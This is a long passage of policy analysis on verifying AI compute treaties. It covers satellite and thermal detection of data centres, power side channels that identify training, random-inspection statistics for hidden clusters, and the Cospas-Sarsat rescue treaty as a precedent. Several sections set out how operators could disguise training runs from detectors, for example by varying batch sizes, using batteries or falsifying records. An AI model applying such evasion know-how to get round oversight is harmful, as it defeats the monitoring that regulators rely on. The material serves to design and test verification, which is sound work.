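Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* gives a higher estimate for another campus in Inner Mongolia than the database gives for Horinger. The chips there may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. VNET, which runs the site, has said that the campus handles training-related requests, so the evidence about training there comes from the operator.

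### Checking what companies announce

Satellite images are especially useful for testing a claim that someone has already made. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests such claims for two sites. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent check on that method.

One site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in October 2024. Khazna said that work had begun, and a free, low-resolution image from the day before confirms this. In April 2025 the company announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study. The company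 had first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but in its April update it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026.

The other site is Colossus, the older data centre of the AI company xAI, in Memphis, Tennessee. The city's utility had published a map of two substations there, one of 8 megawatts and one that would supply 150. Images show a third about the same size as the larger one, so the author inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. This is consistent with the additional 150 megawatts the utility had announced for xAI. Epoch AI's estimates for the whole site, which draw on its cooling equipment, range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure is 300.

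The gas turbines at Colossus are the clearest case of outside monitoring changing what a company did. xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, but in early 2025 an aerial photograph showed 35. After public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent turbines. An image from October shows 12. Someone commissioned a flight to take the first photograph, although according to the study a satellite could also have counted the turbines.

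In both cases the analysts knew where to look. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch, because the buildings can look too generic. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing, argued in late 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. According to the study, images cannot show the chips but can still be used to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's later results support the study on power, but Heim and Pilz still have a point about chips, because the chip estimates depend on sales data.

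### Searching without a lead

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested whether software could recognise data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, his 2025 classifier found every data centre in its sample that could draw more than 10 megawatts. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to determine the detection limit precisely, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis.

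Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a limit at about that size. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and smaller sites use the same kinds of cooling unit as hospitals and supermarkets. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres. A row of large towers beside a building that small would stand out, because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

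The classifier's perfect score above 10 megawatts measures only whether it missed sites. A search of a whole country would also need a very low false-alarm rate, because ordinary large buildings vastly outnumber data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect satellites to have trouble telling data centres from other industrial buildings, and doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Baker and colleagues would therefore pair satellite images with inspections of suspect sites. They also suggest asking data-centre suppliers, since a builder needs many specialised components besides chips.

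A detection limit of 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, would be low enough for California's threshold but not for the much lower one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The sceptics' best arguments are that developers could use smaller sites or deliberately disguise their training runs.

### What thermal images add

An ordinary photograph shows cooling equipment but often not whether it is running, which a thermal image can reveal. Scher and Thiergart note that a working data centre may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day because its chips and cooling run constantly. A warehouse warms up in the sun and cools at night, so a thermal image taken before dawn should separate the two better than one taken at noon.

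*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by the satellite data analysis company SynMax, describes a 50-megawatt hall at the Vineland data centre with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone photographs from March 2026 show a finished building with all its rooftop cooling installed, and an observer with only those photographs might have thought it was operating. SynMax's thermal review found that it was not operating.

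Commercial satellites can now take thermal images of data centres in some detail. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one of a large data centre in Rockdale, Texas, that shows heat at the cooling systems and substations. Its 3.5-metre resolution is too coarse to count most fans but fine enough to distinguish individual buildings or banks of chillers. The company launched a second satellite, HotSat-2, in March 2026.

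The computers at the Rockdale site mine bitcoin, which an AI treaty would not restrict, but they turn electricity into heat just as AI chips do. Thermal images can show that a building's computers are using a lot of power, but identifying what they are computing requires other evidence.

### Signs of training in a chip's power supply

A busy AI data centre may be running finished models to answer users' questions, which is called inference, rather than training new ones. Epoch AI classifies a site as an AI data centre by its hardware, regardless of how it is used. Epoch's analysts sometimes do not know who uses a site, because AI companies rent capacity from cloud companies on terms that are often secret.

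Training and inference draw power differently. Inference only runs the model, while training also updates the parameters after each batch of data. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, which uses less power than arithmetic, so the chip's power draw dips briefly.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, looked for such differences on a real chip. They clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200, the H100's successor, and took ten million readings a second. Their 930 five-second recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Software trained on the recordings told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

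They then tried to fool the software by disguising training as inference in four ways, which slowed training by 28–69%. They tested the software on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training recordings for three of the disguises. The fourth mixed long stretches of real inference with occasional small updates to a few add-on parameters. The software caught 48–88% of these recordings, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule that checked for the dip. That disguise is of limited use for building a large new model because it leaves most of the parameters unchanged.

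Nvidia's chips also report their own power use, and software can recognise training well from those reports if the owner is honest. A dishonest owner could replay old readings. An inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but someone has to install it on the server and probably watch over it. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, so their results may not hold for other models.

### The rhythm of training at a building's power meter

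In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked whether one meter on a building's electricity supply could detect a training run inside. In a large training run, thousands of chips each calculate their share of a step and then stop to exchange results. Power drops by about 30% during the exchange and rises again when the next step begins. This cycle repeats about once a second throughout the run.

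This cycle stands out because the chips go through it at the same time. When 10,000 chips fluctuate together, their total varies by 10,000 times as much as a single chip. If they fluctuated independently, their ups and downs would mostly cancel, and the total would vary by only about 100 times as much (the square root of 10,000). Inference has no single rhythm, because requests arrive at random and the mix of work constantly changes.

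A simple test would look for a peak at one frequency. But the rhythm of a real run wanders, since every step waits for the slowest chip and the slowest chip changes. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar, which listens for sounds from ships, and from searches for gravitational waves. It works in four steps:

- Cut five minutes of meter readings into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
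- For each piece, measure how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz stands above the typical level.
- Find the path through the 36 pieces with the highest total, subtracting a penalty each time the path jumps to another frequency.
- Raise an alarm if the average score along the best path passes a threshold.

Cospas-Sarsat's Doppler method also follows a changing frequency, but it fits a curve whose shape is known in advance. The training detector has no known curve to fit, so it accepts any frequency path that changes slowly.

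Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of five-minute windows without a large run would raise a false alarm. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the detector caught at least 96% of windows with a run, even when the rhythm wandered a lot. A test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the rhythm was perfectly steady but only 23% after moderate wandering.

An ordinary meter is enough if it takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. When readings were averaged over a full second, detection fell to about a third, because each reading mixed the high and low halves of the cycle. A utility meter that records one total every few minutes would miss the cycle completely, so watching a whole grid for training would take different equipment.

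### What it costs to hide the rhythm

An operator who knows about the detector can try to disturb the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of doing so at various strengths, for a total of 46 settings. In 43 of them, the detector still caught at least 95% of windows. Random pauses between steps hid at most 24% of windows, at a setting that made training take 159% longer.

Only one approach worked well. The operator varies how much data the chips process before each update, so some steps are short and others very long. The chips stay busy, but the model learns less from each piece of data. The researchers measured this effect by training a small model of 30 million parameters on one chip.

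| Way of hiding | Five-minute windows hidden | Extra cost | Runs caught within a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pauses, most effective setting | 24% | 159% more time | Not tested |
| Varied steps, larger on average | 55% | 267% more computation | 100% |
| Varied steps, same average size | 73% | 93% more computation | 87% |

The results in the last column come from watching for longer. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate per window would produce about three false alarms a day at every site with no training run. Kimpson and colleagues avoided this by combining the scores. Each window raises or lowers a running total, and the alarm sounds only when the total passes a limit set for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per day-long check. In the case with the 87% result, the detector caught 44% of the runs within an hour and 75% within six hours.

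More time would not help much with the 26 of 200 runs (13%) that escaped, because the evidence against 25 of them was not growing on average. Those 25 happened to have a rhythm at which the disguise works best. An operator who knew this could choose that rhythm on purpose, so 87% probably overstates the detection rate against a well-informed opponent.

Hiding a training run would still slow it down. At a 93% penalty, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 H100s would take almost two months instead of one, and that delay would matter to a company racing its rivals. But the 93% estimate comes from a model thousands of times smaller than the ones a treaty would cover, and Kimpson and colleagues do not know whether it holds at full scale.

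All the power readings in these tests came from simulations. The simulated training followed published measurements, but the researchers wrote the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real recordings. They plan to measure a real group of chips next. Until then, the detection and false-alarm rates are predictions of how well detection would work in a real data centre.

The verifier also has to install the meter at the site and protect it from tampering. Although the meter is outside the computers, the owner or the owner's government has to let the verifier in. This monitoring can show that a known site is doing something its owner didn't declare, but it can't help find an unknown site. Sites permitted to do small training runs are harder to check, because the detector also picks up the rhythm of those runs and doesn't measure how much computation they use.

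Large batteries could also smooth the load before it reaches the meter. Grid operators want data centres to do this because the swings are bad for the network, so a battery would not prove bad intent. The verifier would have to put the meter between the battery and the computers, or on the battery itself, because the battery would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

### When most sites are innocent

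Even a good detector raises many false alarms if hidden runs are rare, as the 96.6% false-alert rate for beacons shows. Suppose that a verifier makes 1,000 day-long checks and that one of them covers a hidden run, disguised in the best way that Kimpson and colleagues found. With an 87% detection rate, the expected number of real alarms is 0.87. With a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the other 999 checks produce about one false alarm. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore

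0.87 / (0.87 + 1.0) ≈ 47%

The case depends heavily on a false-alarm rate that is hard to measure. In 2,000 simulated days without a hidden run, the detector raised three false alarms, a rate of 0.15%. With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%.

| False-alarm rate per check | False alarms in 999 innocent checks | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
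| 0.05% | 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.1% | 1.0 | 47% |
| 0.15% | 1.5 | 37% |
| 0.44% | 4.4 | 17% |

Any of these would be a far better ratio than Cospas-Sarsat's. But a rescue centre can often dismiss a false alert by phoning the beacon's owner, who has every reason to tell the truth. A verifier would learn much less from phoning the operator of a suspicious data centre.

The easiest way to tell training runs from false alarms is to monitor for a second day. A training run lasts for weeks, so one that the detector can catch should set it off again the next day. A chance false alarm should not recur, and the probability of two in a row at the same site would be about one in a million if the days were independent.

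But some false alarms would come back because the detector responds to any steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues point out that large batches of inference and some scientific computing can have one. The power controller on Nvidia's A100, an older chip, also produces one at about 0.4 hertz. Gravitational-wave observatories have the same trouble with hums from their own instruments, so they keep a list of known frequencies to ignore. A verifier could make a similar list for each data centre, but an operator who saw it could run training at one of the listed frequencies.

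## The case that hidden computing capacity cannot be ruled out

A power meter can reveal undeclared training only at a site inspectors already know about, and a treaty could also fail because of a site nobody has found. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as dangerous models need less computation, hidden sites will be the first problem inspectors can't solve. Finding undeclared sites depends much more on their size than controlling known sites or tracking new chips does.

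### How detection weakens as sites shrink

A large site stands out mainly because of its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten trace how that clue fades as the site gets smaller.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an outsider could notice | Detection if nobody disguises the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant and power supply | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or big chillers beside a small building | Mostly reliable |
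| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | Much weaker |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost impossible from outside |

More ordinary buildings also look similar as data centres get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. At the smallest size, the computers fit into a 12-metre shipping container, and 43% of American commercial buildings have the matching type of air-conditioning unit.

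Other methods have similar limits. A steady load of 10 megawatts shows up in a utility's records, but so do the loads of smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over the country. Sensors for sound and vibration have to be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but not search a country.

All of this assumes that the owner does not try to hide. If the owner does try, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Such a site would be big enough to matter, since at 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ in a month.

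This conclusion rests on a lack of public evidence that detection would work, and it does not establish that hiding would succeed. Koopmanschap and Barten say the effect of deliberate concealment is under-investigated and note that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

### Chips without a known address

A hidden site needs chips, so records of chip sales limit how much hidden capacity there can be. Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's figures, which put the world stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s. Analysts could trace 78% of that stock (15.7 million) to a company that owned them, but only 15% to a particular place. Epoch AI's map still covers less than half of the world's AI computing.

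Of the 4.5 million chips with no named owner, about 1.1 million went to Chinese buyers and 3.4 million to other buyers. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, these other buyers include smaller cloud companies, state-backed projects, businesses and scientific laboratories. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary use by owners analysts have not yet listed. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of them, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

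A million H100-equivalents is a very loose limit. Running together at 40% of peak, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. One owner is unlikely to have collected them all, but a hidden cluster of well over 100,000 would be consistent with the sales records.

Sales records can also be wrong about who has the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Known cases account for nearly 300,000, though courts have not yet ruled on many of the allegations. Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing import records with an inventory revealed that gap without any search for buildings.

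Chinese law does not forbid the sale of smuggled chips, so buyers may run them in ordinary data centres that China would declare to a treaty inspectorate. But smuggling shows that many chips can change hands without a reliable record.

If a treaty ensured that every new chip went to a known site, inspectors would have to find only the chips that were already missing when it began. The world's stock of chips is growing fast, so the longer governments wait to start tracking them, the more they will have to find.

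### Why the size that matters may keep falling

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and chipmakers keep getting more computation from each watt. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, uses an estimate that the methods for the main stage of training become three times as efficient each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an increase in computation per watt by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If both trends continued, the power needed to train a model of a given ability would fall by a factor of about 4.8 a year.

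A run that needs a 10-megawatt site today would then need about 2.1 megawatts after one year, 430 kilowatts after two and 90 kilowatts after three. The 90-kilowatt site would have no cooling towers and would fit in a shipping container.

A treaty might slow this down. Rahman assumes that under strict limits on AI development, software would improve by 50% a year and hardware by 6%. If power use followed those rates, the same fall would take about ten years. However, Koopmanschap and Barten note that a limit would still have to be lowered repeatedly to keep covering models of the same ability. They leave open how far restrictions on research could slow the trend.

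A small hidden site is more worrying if models become dangerous at a fixed level of ability, because it will eventually be able to reach that level as training becomes more efficient. The risk is smaller if the danger comes from having a better model than everyone else, because developers with large declared sites benefit from the same improvements.

A developer could also spread its chips across several sites. Rahman concludes that monitoring power and heat would miss training dispersed over enough small sites, but that chip registers, whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together make it detectable. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge undersea sites a relatively unlikely way to hide chips. They think such sites would be easiest to detect during construction and maintenance,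 but that some risk remains.

Scher and Thiergart think a state that already had the chips could probably hide clusters of 5,000. Baker and colleagues expect dispersed training to weaken the search for hidden clusters much more than it weakens whistleblower programmes or the tracking of chips from the factory.

### Searching the electricity records

Parshall (2026) gives the most detailed reply to the sceptics in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, which examines how small a site a country could find in its own electricity data. Parshall starts with 16 H100s, the largest cluster that could go unregistered under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. With cooling, this cluster draws about 26 kilowatts day and night. The average American household draws 1.2 kilowatts, so the cluster would be obvious on a home's meter.

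That leaves about 21 million commercial and industrial meters in the United States. Only about 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and most of those use much less power at night. Engineers measure this with the load factor:

load factor = average load / peak load

The load factor of a typical business is about 0.5, while that of a cluster that trains continuously is close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. A hidden cluster with its own meter would therefore stand out.

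Hourly readings are enough for this test because it checks only for a large, steady load, not for the pattern of power use during training. About 85% of American commercial meters already take readings at least that often.

Utilities already search for hidden loads of this kind. Sacramento's electricity company gave police lists of customers who averaged more than 3.8 kilowatts, to find cannabis growers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, has sued over the practice. In British Columbia, growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that this involved some 4,000 sites of 20 to 40 kilowatts at the peak. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering its lines with the power it billed to customers, and eventually cut theft by more than 80%.

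The Canadian case is encouraging but not a close match. BC Hydro credits the reduction in theft to its whole smart-meter programme, and theft was already falling before the utility added measurements from the power lines. The comparison also finds only unpaid power, so a developer who paid the bill would leave no gap between the two totals.

A cluster is much harder to find if it shares a meter with a larger customer. For this case, Parshall assumes that the records reveal any cluster that uses at least a fifth of the customer's power, but none that uses less. About 235,000 American sites are large enough to contain a 16-chip cluster below that share. Inspectors would have to visit some of them.

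### How many visits would find a hidden network

Suppose that *k* of the *N* candidate sites contain a hidden cluster. Inspectors choose *n* sites at random and visit each one once. If a visit always finds what is there, each hidden cluster escapes with probability 1 − n/N. When *N* is large, the chance that all of them escape is very close to

(1 − n/N)ᵏ

The inspectors want a probability *P* of finding at least one, so the chance that all escape must be 1 − P. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

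n = N [1 − (1 − P)^(1/k)]

Take 235,000 candidate sites, 131 hidden clusters and a 95% chance of finding at least one. Then 0.05 to the power 1/131 is 0.9774, and

n = 235,000 × (1 − 0.9774) ≈ 5,300

Inspectors would therefore visit about 5,300 sites (2.3% of the total), or about 2,650 a year over two years. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

Completing 10²⁶ FLOP in two years would take 131 clusters of 16 chips, assuming a low-precision number format in which an H100 runs about twice as fast as in the more common one. In the common format, the run would need about twice as many clusters, and inspectors would need about half as many visits.

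The number of visits changes greatly with *k*. All the rows below assume 235,000 candidates and a 95% chance of success.

| Training computation | Hidden 16-chip clusters (*k*) | Share of candidates to visit | Visits over two years | Visits a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 78% | 182,000 | 91,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 21% | 48,000 | 24,000 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2.3% | 5,300 | 2,700 |
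| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 0.23% | 540 | 270 |

When there are many hidden clusters, the formula is close to n = 3N/k, so ten times as many clusters require a tenth of the visits. Inspectors need to find only one cluster, so a small run is harder to detect than a large one, which has to hide many. Inspectors would have to check most of the candidate sites to enforce the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues with random visits. Parshall's reply is therefore good for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, doubtful for 10²⁵ and poor for 10²⁴.

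The two-year period is an estimate of how long a hidden run is worth continuing before someone who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it. The limit is one divided by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware, software and spending. The rates Rahman assumes for a world with a treaty add up to about 0.49, which gives two years. At today's rates, the limit would be about four and a half months.

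A developer would gain little against random visits by finishing sooner. Finishing in one year instead of two takes twice as many clusters, so inspectors need half as many visits in total. They have half the time to make them, so the number of visits per year stays the same.

Larger clusters are easier to find because fewer sites can contain them. Fewer than 1,000 American sites have enough power that a 2,048-chip cluster would use less than a fifth of it, and Parshall calculates that 329 visits a year would find one such cluster. If inspectors didn't know the cluster's size, they would need about 6,700 visits a year to find a 10²⁶ FLOP run and 40,000 to find a 10²⁵ FLOP run.

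The target probability affects the number of visits needed less than the number of clusters does. With 131 clusters, a 90% chance of success takes about 4,100 visits and a 99% chance about 8,100. The right target depends on what a violator expects to gain. A rational developer cheats only if the gain, multiplied by the chance of escaping, exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If the chance of being caught is 95%, the gain must be more than 19 times the penalty, and a government that expected a decisive military advantage might think that it was.

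### Where the electricity method stops

The figure of 5,300 visits depends on inspectors never overlooking a cluster and on electricity records always revealing one that uses a fifth of a customer's power. If inspectors missed the cluster in half of their visits to sites that had one, they would need twice as many visits.

Parshall also tested a very simple search of the records that flagged any meter whose monthly use rose by at least 20% and stayed up for six months. For the test, Parshall added an artificial 26-kilowatt load to 804 real meters. After adjustment for the American mix of customers, the search missed 17–26% of the added loads. Adding the missed customers to the candidate sites multiplies the number of visits by 1.9. If half of the visits also failed, the 5,300 visits would become about 20,000 over two years, which a large agency could still manage. For a 10²⁵ FLOP run, however,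 the number would be about 90,000 a year.

The same search flagged 17 of the 804 meters when they had no added load. At that rate it would flag about 20,000 of the 943,000 larger commercial buildings, and someone would have to check those as well. More advanced methods should do better than this simple search, but Parshall has not measured their error rates.

Searching the whole grid for the regular power fluctuations that training causes is further from being practical. The United States has about 200,000 feeder lines, which carry power from substations to neighbourhoods, so one false alarm a day on each would produce six million a month.

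Electricity records also cover only grid power, and Parshall sets off-grid supply aside. This omission matters more as more data centres build their own power plants. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity of this kind in the United States. A large site's gas plant is easy to see from above, as the turbines at xAI's Colossus were, but a small generator is not.

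The method's most serious limit is that it requires honest data from the country under inspection. A government looking for a private company's hidden clusters can order utilities to hand over records and send inspectors to any site, but a government hiding its own clusters controls both the records and access to the sites. Parshall claims success only for the domestic case, so the reply leaves Koopmanschap and Barten's argument about rival states largely intact. Outsiders can still use satellites without permission, but satellite detection becomes unreliable below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

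### What silence proves

Many people in distress have no working beacon, so a quiet 406 MHz band does not show that everyone is safe. The absence of a signal is evidence that nothing is wrong only to the extent that a problem would have produced one.

Probability theory gives this an exact form. Let *h* be the probability, before any search, that a hidden site exists, and *D* the chance that the search would have found it. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to

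h (1 − D) / [h (1 − D) + (1 − h)]

Suppose that *h*, the probability that hidden computing capacity exists, is 20%. After a search finds nothing, *h* stays at 20% if the search had no chance of detecting such capacity, falls to 11% if it had a 50% chance, and falls to about 1.2% if it had a 95% chance.

Epoch AI's searches for data centres mostly start from published leads, which are much scarcer in some countries than in others. Only three of the 86 sites on its map in September 2026 were in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to where companies are building. An empty stretch of western China on the map is therefore weak evidence that the area has no data centres.

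Failing to find hidden computing sites would be evidence that a defined area has none only if searchers examined every building there above a certain size, not only places that someone had mentioned. They would also have to know what share of such sites they detect, including disguised ones. To measure this, treaty inspectors could adapt the idea of Cospas-Sarsat's reference beacons by having one team choose or disguise test sites and another search for them without knowing where they are.

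Such a test needs a fair number of sites. If a search finds 95% of sites, its chance of finding 59 in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or slightly under 5%. Searchers who found all 59 could therefore be 95% confident that their detection rate was at least 95%. They would need to find 299 in a row to show a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence.

Estimates of a hidden total vary widely when the detection rate is unknown. To estimate the number of smuggled chips, Epoch AI assumed that authorities and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of them. If 300,000 chips were known, the total would be 375,000 at the 80% rate and 3 million at the 10% rate, before adjusting for false allegations. Epoch AI based its middle estimate of the detection rate, 25%, partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

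Random inspections avoid much of this problem because the inspectors choose the sites themselves and can calculate their chance of success. If 5,300 random visits to 235,000 candidate sites find nothing, inspectors can use the inspection formula to conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 131 clusters are hidden. At 16 chips each, 131 clusters would hold about 2,100 H100s. Ten times as many visits would lower the limit to about 12 clusters. Inspectors could rule out hidden clusters entirely only by visiting every site and overlooking nothing.

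The sceptics are right that no practical search can completely rule out hidden computing. But a search can show that the hidden amount is probably below some limit, and a treaty can work if that limit is too low to train a dangerous model in time. The sceptics' best argument is therefore that dangerous models are taking less and less computation to train. A limit of 2,100 H100s may be reassuring this year and useless a few years later, even if inspectors do their work equally well.

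Finding no hidden sites is much stronger evidence that none exist when several independent methods have been used. If satellites, electricity records and chip accounts each missed 30% of hidden sites, and their misses were unrelated, only 2.7% of sites would escape all three. But the misses would be related if a determined state were hiding the sites, because it could falsify the electricity records and the chip accounts together. A site that is well hidden on one visit is also likely to be well hidden on the next.

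Insiders are harder for a state to control, and their number grows with the number of sites. Suppose each hidden site had a 2% chance of producing a whistleblower, independently of the others. With 131 sites, the chance of at least one whistleblower would be 93%, so the absence of any would be fairly good evidence against a network of that size. With a single site, the chance would be only 2%, so the absence of a whistleblower would be almost no evidence that the site didn't exist.

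## Who owns the sensors, who receives the alert and who acts

A whistleblower's or inspector's discovery of a hidden site has no effect until it reaches someone who believes it and can act on it. Under the short treaty that governs Cospas-Sarsat, each country owns the equipment it supplies, and the rescue service responsible for the area receives the alert and decides whether to send help. The systems that look for nuclear tests and undeclared nuclear material work differently, because the states they monitor may not want the tests or material to be found.

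### From an experiment to a treaty

In 1967 Carla Corbus, aged 16, survived an aircraft crash in California and starved to death before anyone reached her. Levesque (2010), in *Cospas-Sarsat 1979-2009*, credits that accident with prompting Congress to act on emergency transmitters for light aircraft. By the mid-1970s more than 250,000 were in use, but searchers had to fly over them to pick up the signal. In 1975 Canadian engineers tried picking up the signals with an amateur radio satellite instead, and this worked well enough that Canada, the United States and France planned a joint system called SARSAT.

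Morflot, the Soviet merchant marine ministry, was considering its own satellite system for ships, which became COSPAS. On 23 November 1979, agencies of the four countries signed a memorandum in Leningrad to make the two systems compatible. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan a month later, but all four partners ratified the memorandum in 1980.

On 9 September 1982 the system's first satellite, which was Soviet, picked up the transmitter of a Cessna that had crashed in the Stikine Mountains of British Columbia, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *International Search and Rescue Satellite System*. The next day rescuers reached the three survivors, who were the first people the satellite helped to save. The satellite had been relaying signals for only a few days, and the aircraft carried an old 121.5 MHz transmitter. Levesque thinks the decision to support old transmitters as well as new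 ones mattered politically, because a real rescue impressed officials more than a successful test would have. The first rescue with a 406 MHz beacon came in December 1984, when a rally driver was badly hurt in Somalia.

The partners declared the system operational in 1985, but it was still based on an agreement between agencies. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, would not build its new distress system around 406 MHz beacons until the governments formally committed to keeping the satellites available free of charge. After three years of negotiation, the four governments signed *The International Cospas-Sarsat Programme Agreement* in Paris on 1 July 1988. In August 1993, satellite beacons became compulsory on ships covered by the main maritime safety convention.

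Levesque credits the treaty with protecting the programme during budget reviews and the breakup of the Soviet Union. Russia took over the Soviet obligations in January 1992.

### What each country agreed to

The treaty divides the equipment in orbit into three basic units: the satellite itself, a processor that stores 406 MHz messages, and a repeater that relays signals live. Each party must supply and pay for at least one of these units.

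| Party | Satellites | Processors | Repeaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| United States | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The Soviet Union could provide a complete service alone, while the United States, Canada and France needed one another. Most receivers have flown on satellites that mainly serve another purpose, so no government has had to pay for a fleet just for rescue.

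In Cospas-Sarsat, a country that pays for its own equipment also controls it. Its spending is subject to its own budget process, and nobody can order it to launch a replacement satellite. The treaty describes at least four low-orbit satellites as normal, but it has no penalty for today's shortfall.

The treaty's other terms are similarly light. The four parties split administrative costs equally, although other participants now contribute too. Their council decides unanimously, so any party can block a change. They cannot sue one another over failures, and a dispute goes to arbitration only if those involved agree. A party can leave on one year's notice. The treaty took effect on 30 August 1988 for an initial 15 years and has renewed automatically every five years since, so the current term ends in August 2028.

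Cospas-Sarsat has no inspectors, because no party promised to give anything up. The main way a party could fail the others is to stop providing a service, and they would notice quickly because their own ground stations receive the satellites' signals.

Countries can also take part without supplying anything in orbit. ICAO's membership record, *The International Cospas-Sarsat Programme Agreement*, lists four parties, 30 states that run ground stations or control centres, and nine "user states". Among other things, a user state promises to name a contact point for alerts and, where applicable, to keep a register of its beacons.

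Cospas-Sarsat processes every 406 MHz beacon it detects, whatever the owner's nationality, and sends the alert to the responsible state even if that state has never joined the programme. The service is free to rescue authorities and to the person in distress. "Without discrimination" means that every state can expect the alerts that concern it, but not all the data.

### Why Cold War rivals could agree

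The Soviet Union and its Western partners both wanted to save lives at sea and in the air, and neither side lost anything when the other found a beacon. Cooperation was also practical because they had to share very little. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), a study for the US Congress, attributes the success to COSPAS and SARSAT being separate projects with a common purpose. Each could work alone, and together their satellites passed over any given place more often.

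The partners agreed on radio frequencies and signal formats, held planning meetings and passed messages between control centres, but they exchanged no money or technology. Soviet satellites did not relay signals on 243 MHz, the emergency frequency of Western military aircraft, according to Microwaves & RF's *Cold-War Cooperation Birthed Search And Rescue System* (2011).

An alert also reveals little that a government would want to hide. It gives the identity and position of one craft or person with an active distress beacon. A military that wants to hide a ship or aircraft can keep the beacon off, and the treaty does not require any state to fit beacons.

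The benefits were very unequal at first. By October 1984 rescuers had saved 312 people with the system's help, none of them from the Soviet Union or its allies, because Soviet ships and aircraft did not routinely carry working beacons. More than 200,000 American civilian aircraft carried them. Yet the system often depended entirely on Soviet satellites, especially after the American satellite NOAA-8 failed in June 1984. The Soviet Union kept contributing despite getting few direct benefits, perhaps because it valued the prestige or expected to fit beacons to its own fleet later.

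Cooperation on rescue also outlasted other joint work. The United States let its general agreement with the Soviet Union on space cooperation lapse in 1982, the year of the system's first rescue. Russian navigation satellites have remained part of the system since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and in November 2022 China signed a declaration that added six receivers on its BeiDou satellites.

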